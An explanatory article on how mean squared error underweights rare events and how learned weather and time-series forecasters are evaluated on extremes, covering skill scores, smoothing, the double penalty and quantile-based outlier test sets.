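# How mean squared error treats rare events, and how learned forecasters are tested on outliers

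## What does the mean squared error of a forecaster measure?

The mean squared error (MSE) of a forecaster is the average, over a set of test cases, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A low MSE means the forecasts were, on the whole, close to what happened. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, call squared error the most common score for single-number forecasts. Developers of AI weather models also often train on it. Rare and extreme situations count for little in this average, so some evaluators collect anomalous cases in a separate outlier test set and score the model on those alone.

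### Learned forecasters

A learned forecaster is a model that predicts future values from patterns fitted to past data, not from coded physical laws. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write the forecast as

ŷ(t+h) = g(X(t), θ)

Here X(t) is all the data the model receives up to time t, when the forecast starts, and h is how far ahead the model forecasts. The function g is often a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A forecaster for one weather station might use the last thirty daily temperatures to predict tomorrow's.

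*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google DeepMind model that does the same for the whole globe. The model takes the current state of the world's weather and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state consists of 227 variables, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, for each of about a million grid points. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own predictions as new input, and forty such steps make a ten-day forecast.

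The lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it predicts. A forecast that starts at noon on Monday and predicts conditions at noon on Thursday has a lead time of three days. Errors usually grow with lead time, so evaluators compute a separate score for each lead time. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) instead uses "lead time" for a single step of a model and "forecast time" for the whole period.

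Developers set a model's parameters θ with an algorithm that adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, which is the average error over the cases in a training set. A model can fit these cases closely and still do badly on new ones, so the final score comes from a test set that played no part in training. Developers usually also have a validation set, which they use to compare versions of the model during development. Bi and colleagues trained on the years 1979 to 2017, validated on 2019 and tested on 2018, 2020 and 2021.

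The data are split by whole years because the weather at two o'clock closely resembles the weather at one o'clock. If the hours were shuffled at random, the training set would contain near-copies of the test cases. This resemblance also means that the archive has fewer distinct samples than its hourly count suggests. In *WeatherBench*, a benchmark for learned weather forecasts, Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) count about 350,000 hourly samples in forty years of data, but only some 15,000 assuming a new weather situation each day.

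### MSE and RMSE

For n test cases with forecasts x₁ … xₙ and outcomes y₁ … yₙ,

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²  and  RMSE = √MSE

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is in the same unit as the forecast, while the MSE is in that unit squared. Both rank models in the same order on the same cases. Take five invented daily temperatures in °C, after a Sunday of 19 °C, with three sets of forecasts made one day ahead:

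| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 20 | 22 | 21 | 25 | 24 | | |
| Model | 21 | 22 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 1.8 | 1.34 |
| Persistence | 19 | 20 | 22 | 21 | 25 | 4.6 | 2.14 |
| Climatology | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 5.4 | 2.32 |

The model's errors are 1, 0, 2, −2 and 0. Their squares are 1, 0, 4, 4 and 0, which add up to 9, so the MSE is 9/5 = 1.8. Its square root is 1.34 °C.

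Squaring removes the sign, so an error of two degrees adds the same amount to the mean squared error whether the forecast was too warm or too cold. Squaring also gives large errors more weight, so one error of four degrees adds as much as sixteen errors of one degree. The mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them, is only 1.0 °C for the same model.

For a global model, the average runs over places as well as days. Cells on a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles, so equal weights would give the polar regions too much influence. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), the successor to the 2020 benchmark, therefore weights each squared error by the area of its cell. This gives one RMSE per variable, height and lead time for a full year of global weather.

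### Persistence, climatology and the skill score

An RMSE of 1.34 °C would be a poor result on a tropical island where one day is much like the next, and a good one in a changeable continental spring. Evaluators therefore compare a model with forecasts that take no skill to produce. The persistence forecast is that the future value will equal the latest observed one; in the table it is the row of outcomes moved one day to the right. Climatology is the long-run average for the date, here assumed to be 21 °C all week. The comparison is usually a skill score:

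skill = 1 − MSE of the model / MSE of the reference

A perfect forecaster scores 1, one that does no better than the reference scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The model in the table has a skill of 1 − 1.8/4.6 = 0.61 against persistence and 1 − 1.8/5.4 = 0.67 against climatology. Five days are far too few for a real test. Thursday alone accounts for 16 of the 23 squared degrees in the persistence row.

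Which reference is harder to beat depends on the lead time, because persistence does well a few hours ahead and badly a week ahead. Suppose the weather on the target day is uncorrelated with today's, and both vary around the long-run average with variance σ². The MSE of climatology is then σ². The MSE of persistence is the variance of the difference between two uncorrelated values, σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its RMSE levels off at √2, or about 1.41, times that of climatology. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) gives this limit and counts a forecast as useful only if its RMSE is below that of both references.

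In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random step that averages zero, so the best possible forecast is persistence, which repeats the last value. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any model that beats persistence on a test set does so by chance, and they consider stock prices and wind speeds to be close to random walks.

Papers also define skill differently. Lam and colleagues use the relative difference in RMSE, which is negative when the model is better than the reference. A model whose RMSE is 10% below the reference scores −0.10 on their scale and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 on the scale above.

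### The weather models and their data

Much of the evidence on how learned forecasters handle extremes comes from weather forecasting, and it rests on a few datasets and models. Instruments do not cover every point of the atmosphere, so these forecasters are trained and scored on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a forecast model with the available observations to give a best estimate for every grid point and hour. The usual one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has hourly values since 1940 on a grid of roughly 30 km.

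ERA5 is partly a model product, and its quality varies by variable. Rasp and colleagues warn in *WeatherBench 2* that its precipitation sometimes differs widely from rain gauge measurements. An analysis is the real-time counterpart of ERA5. According to ECMWF's *Integrated Forecasting System*, an analysis combines the latest observations with a recent forecast and is the starting point for each new forecast.

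HRES is ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, a single run of its physics-based model on a grid of about 9 km. A supercomputer starts from the analysis and solves the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics step by step, up to ten days ahead. Forecasters have generally regarded HRES as the best global forecast for that range, so it became the standard baseline for learned models.

In 2020, learned models were far behind ECMWF's operational forecast. The first *WeatherBench*, by Rasp and colleagues, reports the RMSE of five-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above sea level. The operational forecast had an RMSE of 2.03 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), and a simple neural network had 3.37 K. An average for each calendar week had 3.50 K, and persistence had 4.56 K. Persistence's RMSE was thus 1.30 times that of the weekly average, already near the limit of 1.41.

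Squaring these figures gives only approximate skill scores, because that benchmark took the square root of each forecast's mean squared error before averaging. Against the weekly climatology, the physics-based forecast has a skill of about 0.66 and the network only 0.07. The same network has a skill of 0.45 against persistence, so a skill score means little without its reference. A second version of the network, which chained six-hour steps, had an RMSE of 9.69 K and a skill of about −6.7 against the weekly climatology.

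Two years later, a learned forecaster now had a lower error than the operational ECMWF forecast. Huawei's Pangu-Weather uses four neural networks, which step 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, and combines them to reach a given lead time in as few steps as possible. Bi and colleagues tested it on the 500 hPa geopotential, a measure of the height (around 5.5 km) at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value. Maps of it show the large highs and lows. At five days, Pangu-Weather's RMSE was 296.7 m²/s², against 333.7 for the ECMWF forecast.

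The results of such comparisons depend on which data are treated as the truth. HRES starts from its own analysis, so it already differs from ERA5 when the forecast begins. Lam and colleagues therefore scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states. GraphCast, which they had trained to minimize squared error on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

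Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, compared with GraphCast's 36.7 million. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) first trained it on more than a million hours of reanalyses, analyses, forecasts and climate simulations, then adapted it to separate tasks such as weather, air pollution and ocean waves. In the first stage, they minimised the mean absolute error rather than the MSE. They report that Aurora outperformed the leading physics-based model on 92% of targets for weather at 0.1° resolution.

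ECMWF has run its own learned system, the AIFS, in daily operation since February 2025. On 12 May 2026 it stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora. In the same upgrade it dropped the name HRES, and it now calls those forecasts the control run of its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Most published tests on extremes still concern the older models and HRES under its old name.

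### Tails and distribution shift

A quantile is the value below which a given share of a set of numbers falls. If 95 of every 100 July afternoons at a station stay below 31 °C, 31 °C is the 0.95 quantile, or 95th percentile, of its July afternoon temperatures. The tail is the rare, extreme end of the distribution, such as the hottest 1% of those afternoons. In an archive of 15,000 daily weather situations, 1% is 150 cases.

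A tail is fat when extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution (the bell curve). Under a normal distribution, a value more than four standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 31,600 draws, or once in 86 years of independent daily values. If a river's daily flow exceeds that level every few years, the distribution of its flow has a fat tail.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. ECMWF encountered it during the 2026 upgrade. The existing ensemble version of the AIFS did worse when it started from the new physics-based system's analyses, although the weather itself was the same, so ECMWF had to adapt the learned model and switch both systems over on the same day. Changes in the world can also cause distribution shift. Bodnar and colleagues mention that the response to COVID-19 changed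 the sources of air pollution midway through the years Aurora had to learn from.

The first *WeatherBench* paper notes that heat waves and other extremes are rare by definition and contribute little to its main score, the RMSE. It says that evaluating them separately would make sense, but leaves this out because there was no agreed definition of an extreme and no standard way to score one. At the time, no learned model came near the physics-based forecast even on average. Several have now passed it on average, but studies that test them on extremes reach different results, partly because, as Biegert and colleagues found, the ranking depends on the score. It is still unclear whether the model with the lowest average error can be trusted when something unusual happens.

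## Why can a low mean squared error hide bad forecasts of rare events?

A forecaster can have a low MSE and still forecast rare events badly, mainly because these events are a small share of the cases averaged. Squared error also favours cautious forecasts when the outcome is uncertain, and a model trained to reduce it learns mostly from ordinary cases. Some researchers have the opposite complaint, that the MSE depends too much on outliers. Which complaint applies depends on how large the errors on the rare cases are.

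### Rare cases in the average

Divide the test cases into a rare group, which makes up a share p of them, and an ordinary group, which makes up the rest. The sum of all squared errors is the sum over the ordinary cases plus the sum over the rare ones. Dividing by the number of cases gives

MSE = (1 − p) · MSE(ordinary) + p · MSE(rare)

where each term on the right contains the average squared error within its own group. Suppose that 1% of cases are rare and that two models have these errors:

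| | Ordinary cases (99%) | Rare cases (1%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 9 | 1.08 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 12 | 1.06 |

Model A's overall MSE is 0.99 × 1.00 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08, and model B's is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 12 = 1.0605. Model B has the lower MSE, although its MSE on rare cases is a third higher. When rare cases make up 1% of the total (p = 1%), lowering the MSE on ordinary cases by 0.01 offsets an increase of 0.99 on rare ones, so model B would keep its lead until its rare-case MSE reached almost 14. The RMSEs are 1.04 for model A and 1.03 for model B, so a developer who compares the models by either measure on a validation set will choose model B.

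Any average over cases splits in the same way, including the mean absolute error, so this does not depend on squaring. The rare group also need not consist of extreme values. A temperature of −2 °C is ordinary in January in much of Europe but rare in late May, and the formula holds for both.

Rudy and Sapsis (2021), in *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors*, write the same decomposition for a continuous range of outcomes:

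MSE = ∫ p(y) · E[e² | y] dy

Here e is the error, E[e² | y] is the average squared error in cases with outcome y, and p(y) is the probability density, which measures how common that outcome is. Where p(y) is small, the errors can be large without much effect on the integral. Rudy and Sapsis add that a model can miss rare values with very little increase in the MSE if those values lie close to the ordinary ones. If one case in a thousand is 2 units above the usual range and the model always misses such cases by that amount, the MSE rises by only 0.004.

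### The forecast with the lowest expected squared error

Even a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the data will rarely predict extremes if the aim is a low MSE. Let Y be the outcome, x the forecast and μ the mean of Y given everything the forecaster knows, which statisticians call the conditional mean. The error Y − x is the sum of Y − μ and μ − x. After squaring and averaging, the cross term disappears because Y − μ averages zero. This leaves

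E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − x)²

where the expectation and the variance both apply to what is still uncertain when the forecaster issues the forecast. The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is zero if x = μ and positive otherwise, so, as Biegert and colleagues note, the mean is the only forecast that minimises expected squared error.

Suppose a river stands at 1 m, and there is a 10% chance that a storm will raise it to 5 m by tomorrow. The conditional mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 m. A forecast of 1.4 m has an expected squared error of 1.44 m², compared with 1.6 m² for a forecast of 1 m and 14.4 m² for a forecast of 5 m. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error therefore matches neither possible outcome and is 3.6 m below the flood level.

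The law of total variance describes what happens over many days, on each of which the conditional mean is different:

Var(Y) = Var(μ) + E[Var(Y | information)]

The variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the ideal mean forecasts plus the average variance that remains once the forecaster has used all the information. This remaining variance is positive unless the outcomes are perfectly predictable, so ideal mean forecasts vary less than the outcomes.

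The effect on extremes can be large. Suppose the outcome is Y = S + N, where S is a signal the forecaster can know in advance and N is unpredictable noise. S and N are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance ½, so Y has variance 1. Outcomes exceed 1.645, the 95th percentile of Y, 5% of the time. The ideal forecast is S, which has a standard deviation of √½, or about 0.71. The same threshold is 1.645/√½ ≈ 2.33 standard deviations above the mean of S, so the forecasts exceed it only 1% of the time.

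The share of forecasts that exceed the threshold depends strongly on how predictable the outcome is. Ideal forecasts exceed it 3.3% of the time if the signal accounts for 80% of the variance, but only about 0.01% of the time, or once in about 8,500 forecasts, if the signal accounts for 20%. Predictability falls with lead time, so an ideal mean forecast for many days ahead almost never contains an extreme.

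Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, arrive at the same result from the correlation ρ between forecasts and outcomes. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the forecasts have a standard deviation of σ, both with mean zero, the expected MSE is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

For a fixed correlation below 1, this is lowest at σ = ρ, so a forecaster can reduce the MSE by making the forecasts less variable than reality. In the example ρ is 0.71, the standard deviation of S. The following table compares S with three other forecasts of the same outcomes:

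| Forecast | Standard deviation | MSE, all cases | Share of forecasts above the 95th percentile | MSE when the outcome is above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean (always 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 4.39 |
| Signal S | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1% | 1.35 |
| Signal multiplied by 1.41 | 1 | 0.59 | 5% | 0.88 |
| Signal plus new random noise | 1 | 1.00 | 5% | 1.85 |

Multiplying the signal by 1.41 adds no information, because it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged. It raises the MSE by 17% over all cases but lowers it by 35% over the cases with an extreme outcome. The 35% drop does not make the multiplied signal a better forecast of extremes, because the last column leaves out days when the signal predicted an extreme that did not occur.

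The signal plus new random noise is a simple picture of a single run of a perfect physics-based model. Such a run shows one possible course of the weather, with storms and heat waves as frequent as in reality but different in detail from those that occur. Its overall MSE is the same as that of the long-run mean, which never predicts an extreme. When the outcome is extreme, however, the long-run mean's MSE is more than twice the single run's, a difference that the overall score hides.

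This also affects comparisons between learned and physics-based models. *WeatherMesh-3* (2025), which describes a learned global weather model, cautions that a lower RMSE than HRES needs careful interpretation because HRES was not optimised for RMSE. Part of a learned model's advantage may come from forecasts that vary less. Biegert and colleagues found that the AI models they tested forecast extremes less often than they occurred, as one would expect even of an ideal forecaster of the mean.

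### Smooth maps and the double penalty

In weather forecasts, the position of a storm is often the unpredictable part. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 10 m/s in one of two neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the full storm in one cell is either exactly right or off by 10 m/s in both cells, because it misses the storm in one and predicts a storm that doesn't occur in the other. Its sum of squared errors is therefore 0 or 200, which averages 100. A forecast with no storm always has a sum of 100, and a forecast of a 5 m/s increase in both cells always has a sum of 25 + 25 = 50.

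The last forecast, the conditional mean in each cell, has the lowest expected squared error but is certain to be wrong in both cells. A meteorological service that issues warnings for winds 8 m/s above normal would not issue one for this storm based on that forecast. With five equally likely cells instead of two, the conditional mean is only 2 m/s above normal in each.

Meteorologists call the error of 200 for a misplaced storm the double penalty, because the forecast counts as wrong in two places. Leaving the storm out would have given an error of only 100. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that the same happens with shifts in time. A forecast that puts a flood peak one day late has a large error on the day of the flood and another on the following day. Evaluators can avoid the effect at small scales by comparing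 averages over several neighbouring cells.

The double penalty mainly makes physics-based models harder to evaluate. Subich and colleagues point out that it affects a learned model more seriously if the model is trained to minimize MSE, because the model can lower its loss by smoothing features whose position it cannot predict. Small features are usually less predictable than large ones, so they lose most of their strength. Their example is GraphCast's forecast of storm Eunice in February 2022, made three and a half days ahead, which was too smooth and too weak.

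Subich and colleagues also followed a coarse version of GraphCast through its training and compared its temperature patterns at a wavelength of about 400 km with the true ones. Early in training, the forecast patterns became much weaker than the real ones, then partly recovered as the model learned where to place them. Their strength relative to reality stayed close to their correlation with reality, as the formula above predicts. When the developers' training schedule moved on to forecasts of up to 72 hours, the smoothing at longer lead times increased. The full version of GraphCast has grid points about 28 km apart, but the researchers put its effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale with realistic variations, at 1,250 km.

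Other models have the same problem. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates spread over the four seasons. All the network designs trained on MSE produced too little variation at small scales. The shortfall grew with the unpredictable share of the variance, as the law of total variance implies.

How much this matters depends on the use of the forecast. *WeatherMesh-3* argues that a blurry forecast is often less useful than a sharper one with a slightly higher RMSE. *Regional data-driven weather modeling with a global stretched-grid* (2024), which describes a learned model for the Nordic region, argues that smoothing the wind lowers the RMSE but makes the forecast less useful for warnings, for which the exact timing of a storm is often less important. A smooth forecast can still be the best one available,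 however. At most of the wind thresholds tested, this model was better than ECMWF's physics-based model at predicting whether the wind would exceed the threshold, on a score that counts both misses and false alarms. This was mainly because the physics-based model represents strong winds in the Norwegian mountains poorly.

### What a model learns from rare cases

During training, each case changes the model's parameters in proportion to the derivative of its loss. For squared error, the derivative with respect to the forecast x is 2(x − y), where y is the outcome, so larger errors cause larger changes. *L-FNO* (2026), a paper on predicting sparse events, applies this to outcomes that are 1 when an event occurs and 0 otherwise. If events occur in a share p of the time steps and the model must give the same forecast every time, training leads the model to forecast p.

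When p = 1% and the forecast is 0.01, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the forecast is 2 × (0.01 − 1) = −1.98 for an event and 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 for a non-event. One event therefore has 99 times the effect of one non-event, in the opposite direction. Since there are on average 99 non-events for every event, the effects cancel.

A useful model has to distinguish the situations that lead to an event from those that do not. When those situations are rare, they have little weight in the mean squared error. This matters because a real model has a limited number of parameters, which all situations share, and is trained for a limited time on limited data. A change in the parameters that improves the fit on 99 ordinary cases and worsens it on one rare case may well lower the total loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, rarity would not matter, because the model would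 learn the right conditional mean for each situation with no trade-off between them.

According to *L-FNO*, non-events dominate the updates in practice, and the forecasts stay low and nearly constant unless the data contain a strong signal of the event. Developers also compute each update from a small batch of cases. If 1% of independent cases are rare and a batch contains 32, about 72% of batches contain no rare case. A single global weather map, however, has thousands of grid points, so it nearly always contains something unusual somewhere, though the kind of event and its location vary.

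*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the training samples for HRRRCast, a learned regional weather model, are low-intensity cases. Training with an ordinary MSE therefore mainly improves forecasts of common conditions, and mainly harms forecasts of heavy rain and strong radar echoes. HRRRCast's developers give intense events more weight in the loss, which also changes the forecast that minimises the loss.

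A model may forecast too low when an extreme occurs because it has learned too little from rare cases or because it forecasts the conditional mean, and the two causes are easy to confuse. In the first case, more rare examples or longer training could improve the model. In the second, the model could not lower its MSE without new information, and its forecasts would still vary less than the outcomes.

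### Sensitivity to outliers

Developers of models for extremes often say that the MSE neglects extremes. For instance, *MMWSTM-ADRAN+* (2025), a paper on a neural network for climate time series, says that rare extremes add very little to the overall error. In the wider forecasting literature, though, the usual complaint is that the MSE is too sensitive to outliers. Hewamalage and colleagues list it among the measures most susceptible to outliers, since a generally good model can come last because of large errors on a few unusual series.

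*Beyond MSE* (2025) examines how much a single case can change the parameters of a linear regression during training. Under squared error, the case's influence grows with its error, without limit. A few extreme values, some of which may be faulty measurements, can therefore determine much of the fit.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared errors if the forecasts need to capture outliers. Absolute error is less sensitive to outliers, but the forecast that minimises it is the median. In the river example, that forecast would be 1 m despite the 10% chance of a flood. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of products that sell only occasionally. If more than half of the days have no sales, a model that always predicts zero can have the lowest mean absolute error.

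*TailedTS* provides a large test of the complaint about outliers. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *TailedTS*, collected the hourly views of about 3 million Wikipedia pages per month during 2024. The distribution has a very fat tail, as about 5% of pages receive more than 70% of all views. The authors trained simple linear models, which predict the next hour from earlier ones, on 1 to 17 January. They used the following week to tune the settings and the last week of January for the test. One model minimised the squared error, and the other four used losses that grow more slowly with the size of the error, such as the absolute error. These are the RMSEs for pages with different numbers of views in that month:

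| Views in January | Squared loss | Four other losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.39 | 2.31 to 2.64 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 37.06 | 10.03 to 10.91 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1,163.08 | 129.28 to 142.44 |

On the busiest pages, the model trained to minimise squared error had the highest RMSE in the test, about nine times that of the best alternative, and so about 81 times its MSE. This is probably because a few bursts of traffic during the training weeks had a large effect on its parameters and did not recur in the same form.

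The result does not hold on every dataset. On a weather dataset, Chen and colleagues found that the squared loss had the lowest RMSE of the five, 4.08 against 4.09 to 4.54. On electricity use it came fourth, and on road traffic the differences were small. Their scores also cover all hours of the test week, so a lower RMSE does not show that a model predicted the bursts better. A model that ignored the bursts in training might only have smaller errors in the hours between them.

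### Large errors and rare situations

Both complaints are correct, because squaring gives extra weight to large errors but not to rare situations. The MSE on rare cases is 9 for model A and 12 for model B, so the typical error on these cases is 3 to 3.5 times that on ordinary cases. Rare cases still contribute only 8% of model A's total MSE and 11% of model B's. If a model had an MSE of 400 on rare cases and 1 on ordinary cases, its total would be 4 + 0.99 = 4.99, and the rare 1% of cases would contribute 80% of it.

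Rare and ordinary cases contribute equally to the total when MSE(rare) is (1 − p)/p times MSE(ordinary). For p = 1%, that ratio is 99, so the typical error in rare cases must be about ten times as large as in ordinary ones. Below this ratio, the ordinary cases determine most of the score, and above it the rare ones do. The ratio is hard to reach with a normal distribution. For the ideal forecast S, the cases above the 95th percentile have about three times the MSE of the others and contribute 13% of the total. Errors can be much larger for quantities with fat tails, such as river flow and web traffic.

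Both problems can occur in a single dataset if its series differ in scale. *SPADE-S* (2025), which presents a model for forecasting product demand, notes that when all series have the same relative error, each value's weight in the MSE grows with the square of its size. A 10% error for a river flowing at 1,000 m³/s then counts 10,000 times as much as a 10% error for a stream flowing at 10 m³/s.

Across the three groups of Wikipedia pages, weighted by the number of pages in each, the squared-loss model has an MSE of about 90,000. The busiest group makes up 7% of the pages but contributes 99% of this error. Suppose a quiet page that normally gets one view an hour suddenly gets fifty, and the model misses it. The squared error is about 2,400, far below the overall average, so even a major anomaly on a quiet page hardly affects the MSE. Dividing the errors by the usual variability of each series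 would reduce the imbalance between busy and quiet pages, but anomalies would still be rare within each series.

Forecasts of extremes can be too low even when squared error gives the extremes a large weight. Mizukami, Rakovec and colleagues (2019) write in *On the choice of calibration metrics for “high-flow” estimation using hydrologic models* that hydrologists have often fitted river models by squared error in the belief that it emphasises high flows. In their study of 492 river basins in the United States, models fitted this way substantially underestimated the highest flow of the year. This is consistent with the formula of Subich and colleagues, in which the best forecasts under squared error vary less than the outcomes, however large the errors at the peaks.

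### Why the average becomes unstable

If a few cases contribute most of the MSE, its value also depends on how many of them the test set happens to contain. For n independent cases with errors e, the variance of the measured MSE is

Var(MSE) = (E[e⁴] − (E[e²])²) / n

The fourth power appears because the MSE averages squared errors, and the variance of an average depends on the squares of the values being averaged. An error of 20 adds 400 to the sum of squares but 160,000 to the sum of fourth powers.

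Suppose, for simplicity, that the model with a total MSE of 4.99 makes errors of size 1 in all ordinary cases and size 20 in all rare ones. A test set of 1,000 cases then has an expected 10 rare cases, with a standard deviation of about 3. The standard deviation of the measured MSE is 1.26, or 25% of its value. If the errors came from a normal distribution with the same MSE, that standard deviation would be 0.22, or 4.5%. With very fat tails, the fourth moment E[e⁴] can be infinite. The formula then gives no finite value, and the uncertainty shrinks more slowly than the usual 1/√n as data is added.

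*The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling* (2021) examines scores including the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a skill score based on MSE that uses the mean observed flow as its reference. Across a large sample of river catchments, the paper found substantial sampling uncertainty in this score, because the squared errors have a fat-tailed distribution and a few data points can have a large effect on the result. It criticises hydrologists for comparing models on such scores without reporting the uncertainty.

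The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand extreme values from neighbouring grid points and successive days may come from only a few heat waves, and the uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

Even the ranking of models A and B depends on how many rare cases happen to be in the test set. If each model's squared error were the same for every rare case and the same for every common case, model B would have the lower mean squared error on a test set of 1,000 cases with the expected 10 rare ones. With 17 rare cases, model A's would be slightly lower.

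## How do quantile thresholds select the anomalous cases?

To build an outlier test set with quantile thresholds, an evaluator keeps the test cases whose outcomes lie above a high quantile or below a low one. The evaluator chooses a variable, decides whether to remove the seasonal cycle, picks a reference period, computes the quantile for each place and calendar month, and counts the cases beyond it. Each choice affects which cases are in the set, so two studies that both report errors above the 95th percentile may have tested their models on very different weather.

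### Absolute and local thresholds

An absolute threshold, such as 35 °C, is the same everywhere. It suits hazards that depend on a physical limit, such as frost or a river overflowing its banks at a known level. But on a global grid, 35 °C selects mainly desert afternoons, many of them ordinary for the place, and hardly any days in Scandinavia. A local threshold is a quantile of each place's own values, so every place contributes a similar share of its cases. Some of the selected cases are harmless, such as an unusually mild night in a Siberian January.

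Local quantiles suit some variables better than others. If a desert station has rain on fewer than 5% of days, the 95th percentile of its daily rainfall is zero, and every wet day counts as extreme.

The time of day also affects which cases count as extreme. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) define a heat record as a temperature above every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month, at any of four times of day. They tested forecasts for 00 and 12 UTC and found few or no records in South America, Southeast Asia and Australia, probably because neither time falls in the hottest part of the day there. They found more records in these regions when they tested 06 and 18 UTC. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel,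 Spuler and colleagues (2026) instead compute a separate threshold for each hour, so a night-time temperature can qualify without exceeding daytime temperatures.

### Annual and monthly thresholds

Suppose the average temperature at a station rises from 0 °C in January to 20 °C in July along a smooth curve, and daily values vary around the monthly average with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The 95th percentile of daily temperatures over the whole year is then about 22.8 °C.

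| Month | Average | 95th percentile of the month | Share of days above the annual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 °C | 6.6 °C | 0% |
| April | 10 °C | 16.6 °C | 0.1% |
| May | 15 °C | 21.6 °C | 3% |
| June | 18.7 °C | 25.2 °C | 15% |
| July | 20 °C | 26.6 °C | 24% |

June, July and August contain 91% of the days above the annual threshold. That threshold selects a July day of 23 °C, which nearly a quarter of July days match or exceed, but leaves out a January day of 10 °C, which only about one January day in 160 exceeds. Monthly thresholds would select the January day and leave out the July one.

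An annual threshold makes sense if the harm depends on the temperature itself, as with heat stress. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) use annual quantiles for each grid point for this kind of question, and note that crossing them is rarer at some times of year than at others. They also count records separately for each calendar month. Wessel and colleagues use monthly thresholds throughout, so their test includes winter warm spells as well as summer heat waves.

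With one threshold per calendar month, a day's chance of exceeding it varies within the month in spring and autumn, as average temperatures change. At the station above, the average rises by about 5 °C during April, so the chance is 1% on 1 April and 14% on 30 April. Zhang and colleagues tried a 31-day window centred on each date instead, and the number of heat records in 2020 fell from 162,751 to 90,471. In spring, this window includes the warmer days just after a date as well as the cooler ones before it, so the threshold for late April is higher.

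Zu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts*, remove the seasonal cycle before they compare dates. For each grid point and day of the year, they fit a straight line through thirty years of values and subtract it, which removes the normal value for that date and the long-term trend. They then pool the 330 remainders from an 11-day window and take the 10th and 90th percentiles. They add the line back to these percentiles to get the thresholds for each date.

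### Quantiles from the past and from the test set

An evaluator can compute the quantiles from an earlier archive, often the training years, or from the test outcomes themselves. The 95th percentile of the test outcomes always selects 5% of the cases, however extreme the test period was. The number of selected cases therefore doesn't show whether the period was unusual, and a day that counts as extreme in one test year might not in another.

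*MMWSTM-ADRAN+* presents a study of this kind. Its model predicts the next day's maximum temperature in Baghdad, from 2,192 days of data that blend the output of three physics-based weather models. The test set is the last 20%, about 438 days from late 2023 to the end of 2024. *MMWSTM-ADRAN+* reports separate errors for days above the 95th percentile of these test outcomes and below the 5th, about 22 days each, without removing the seasonal cycle. These are the RMSEs in °C for the new model and three other neural networks:

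| Model | All test days | Hottest 5% | Coldest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMWSTM-ADRAN+ | 1.42 | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| N-BEATS | 1.84 | 1.30 | 2.93 |
| Temporal Transformer | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.91 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 3.25 | 2.70 | 3.79 |

Three of the four models had a lower error on the hottest days than on all days. This is not very surprising, because the hottest 5% of days in Baghdad come every summer and the training data included several summers. The test period contains only one summer, which presumably included all 22 hot days. The result shows that the models can forecast midsummer, but it is little evidence of how well they forecast heat that is unusual for the season.

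The small number of days also makes it hard to compare the models. If the errors were independent and normal, an RMSE from 22 days would have a standard error of about 15%, or 0.2 °C here. The difference between 1.30 and 1.37 °C on hot days is much smaller than that. According to the paper, the errors on these small subsets have a higher variance.

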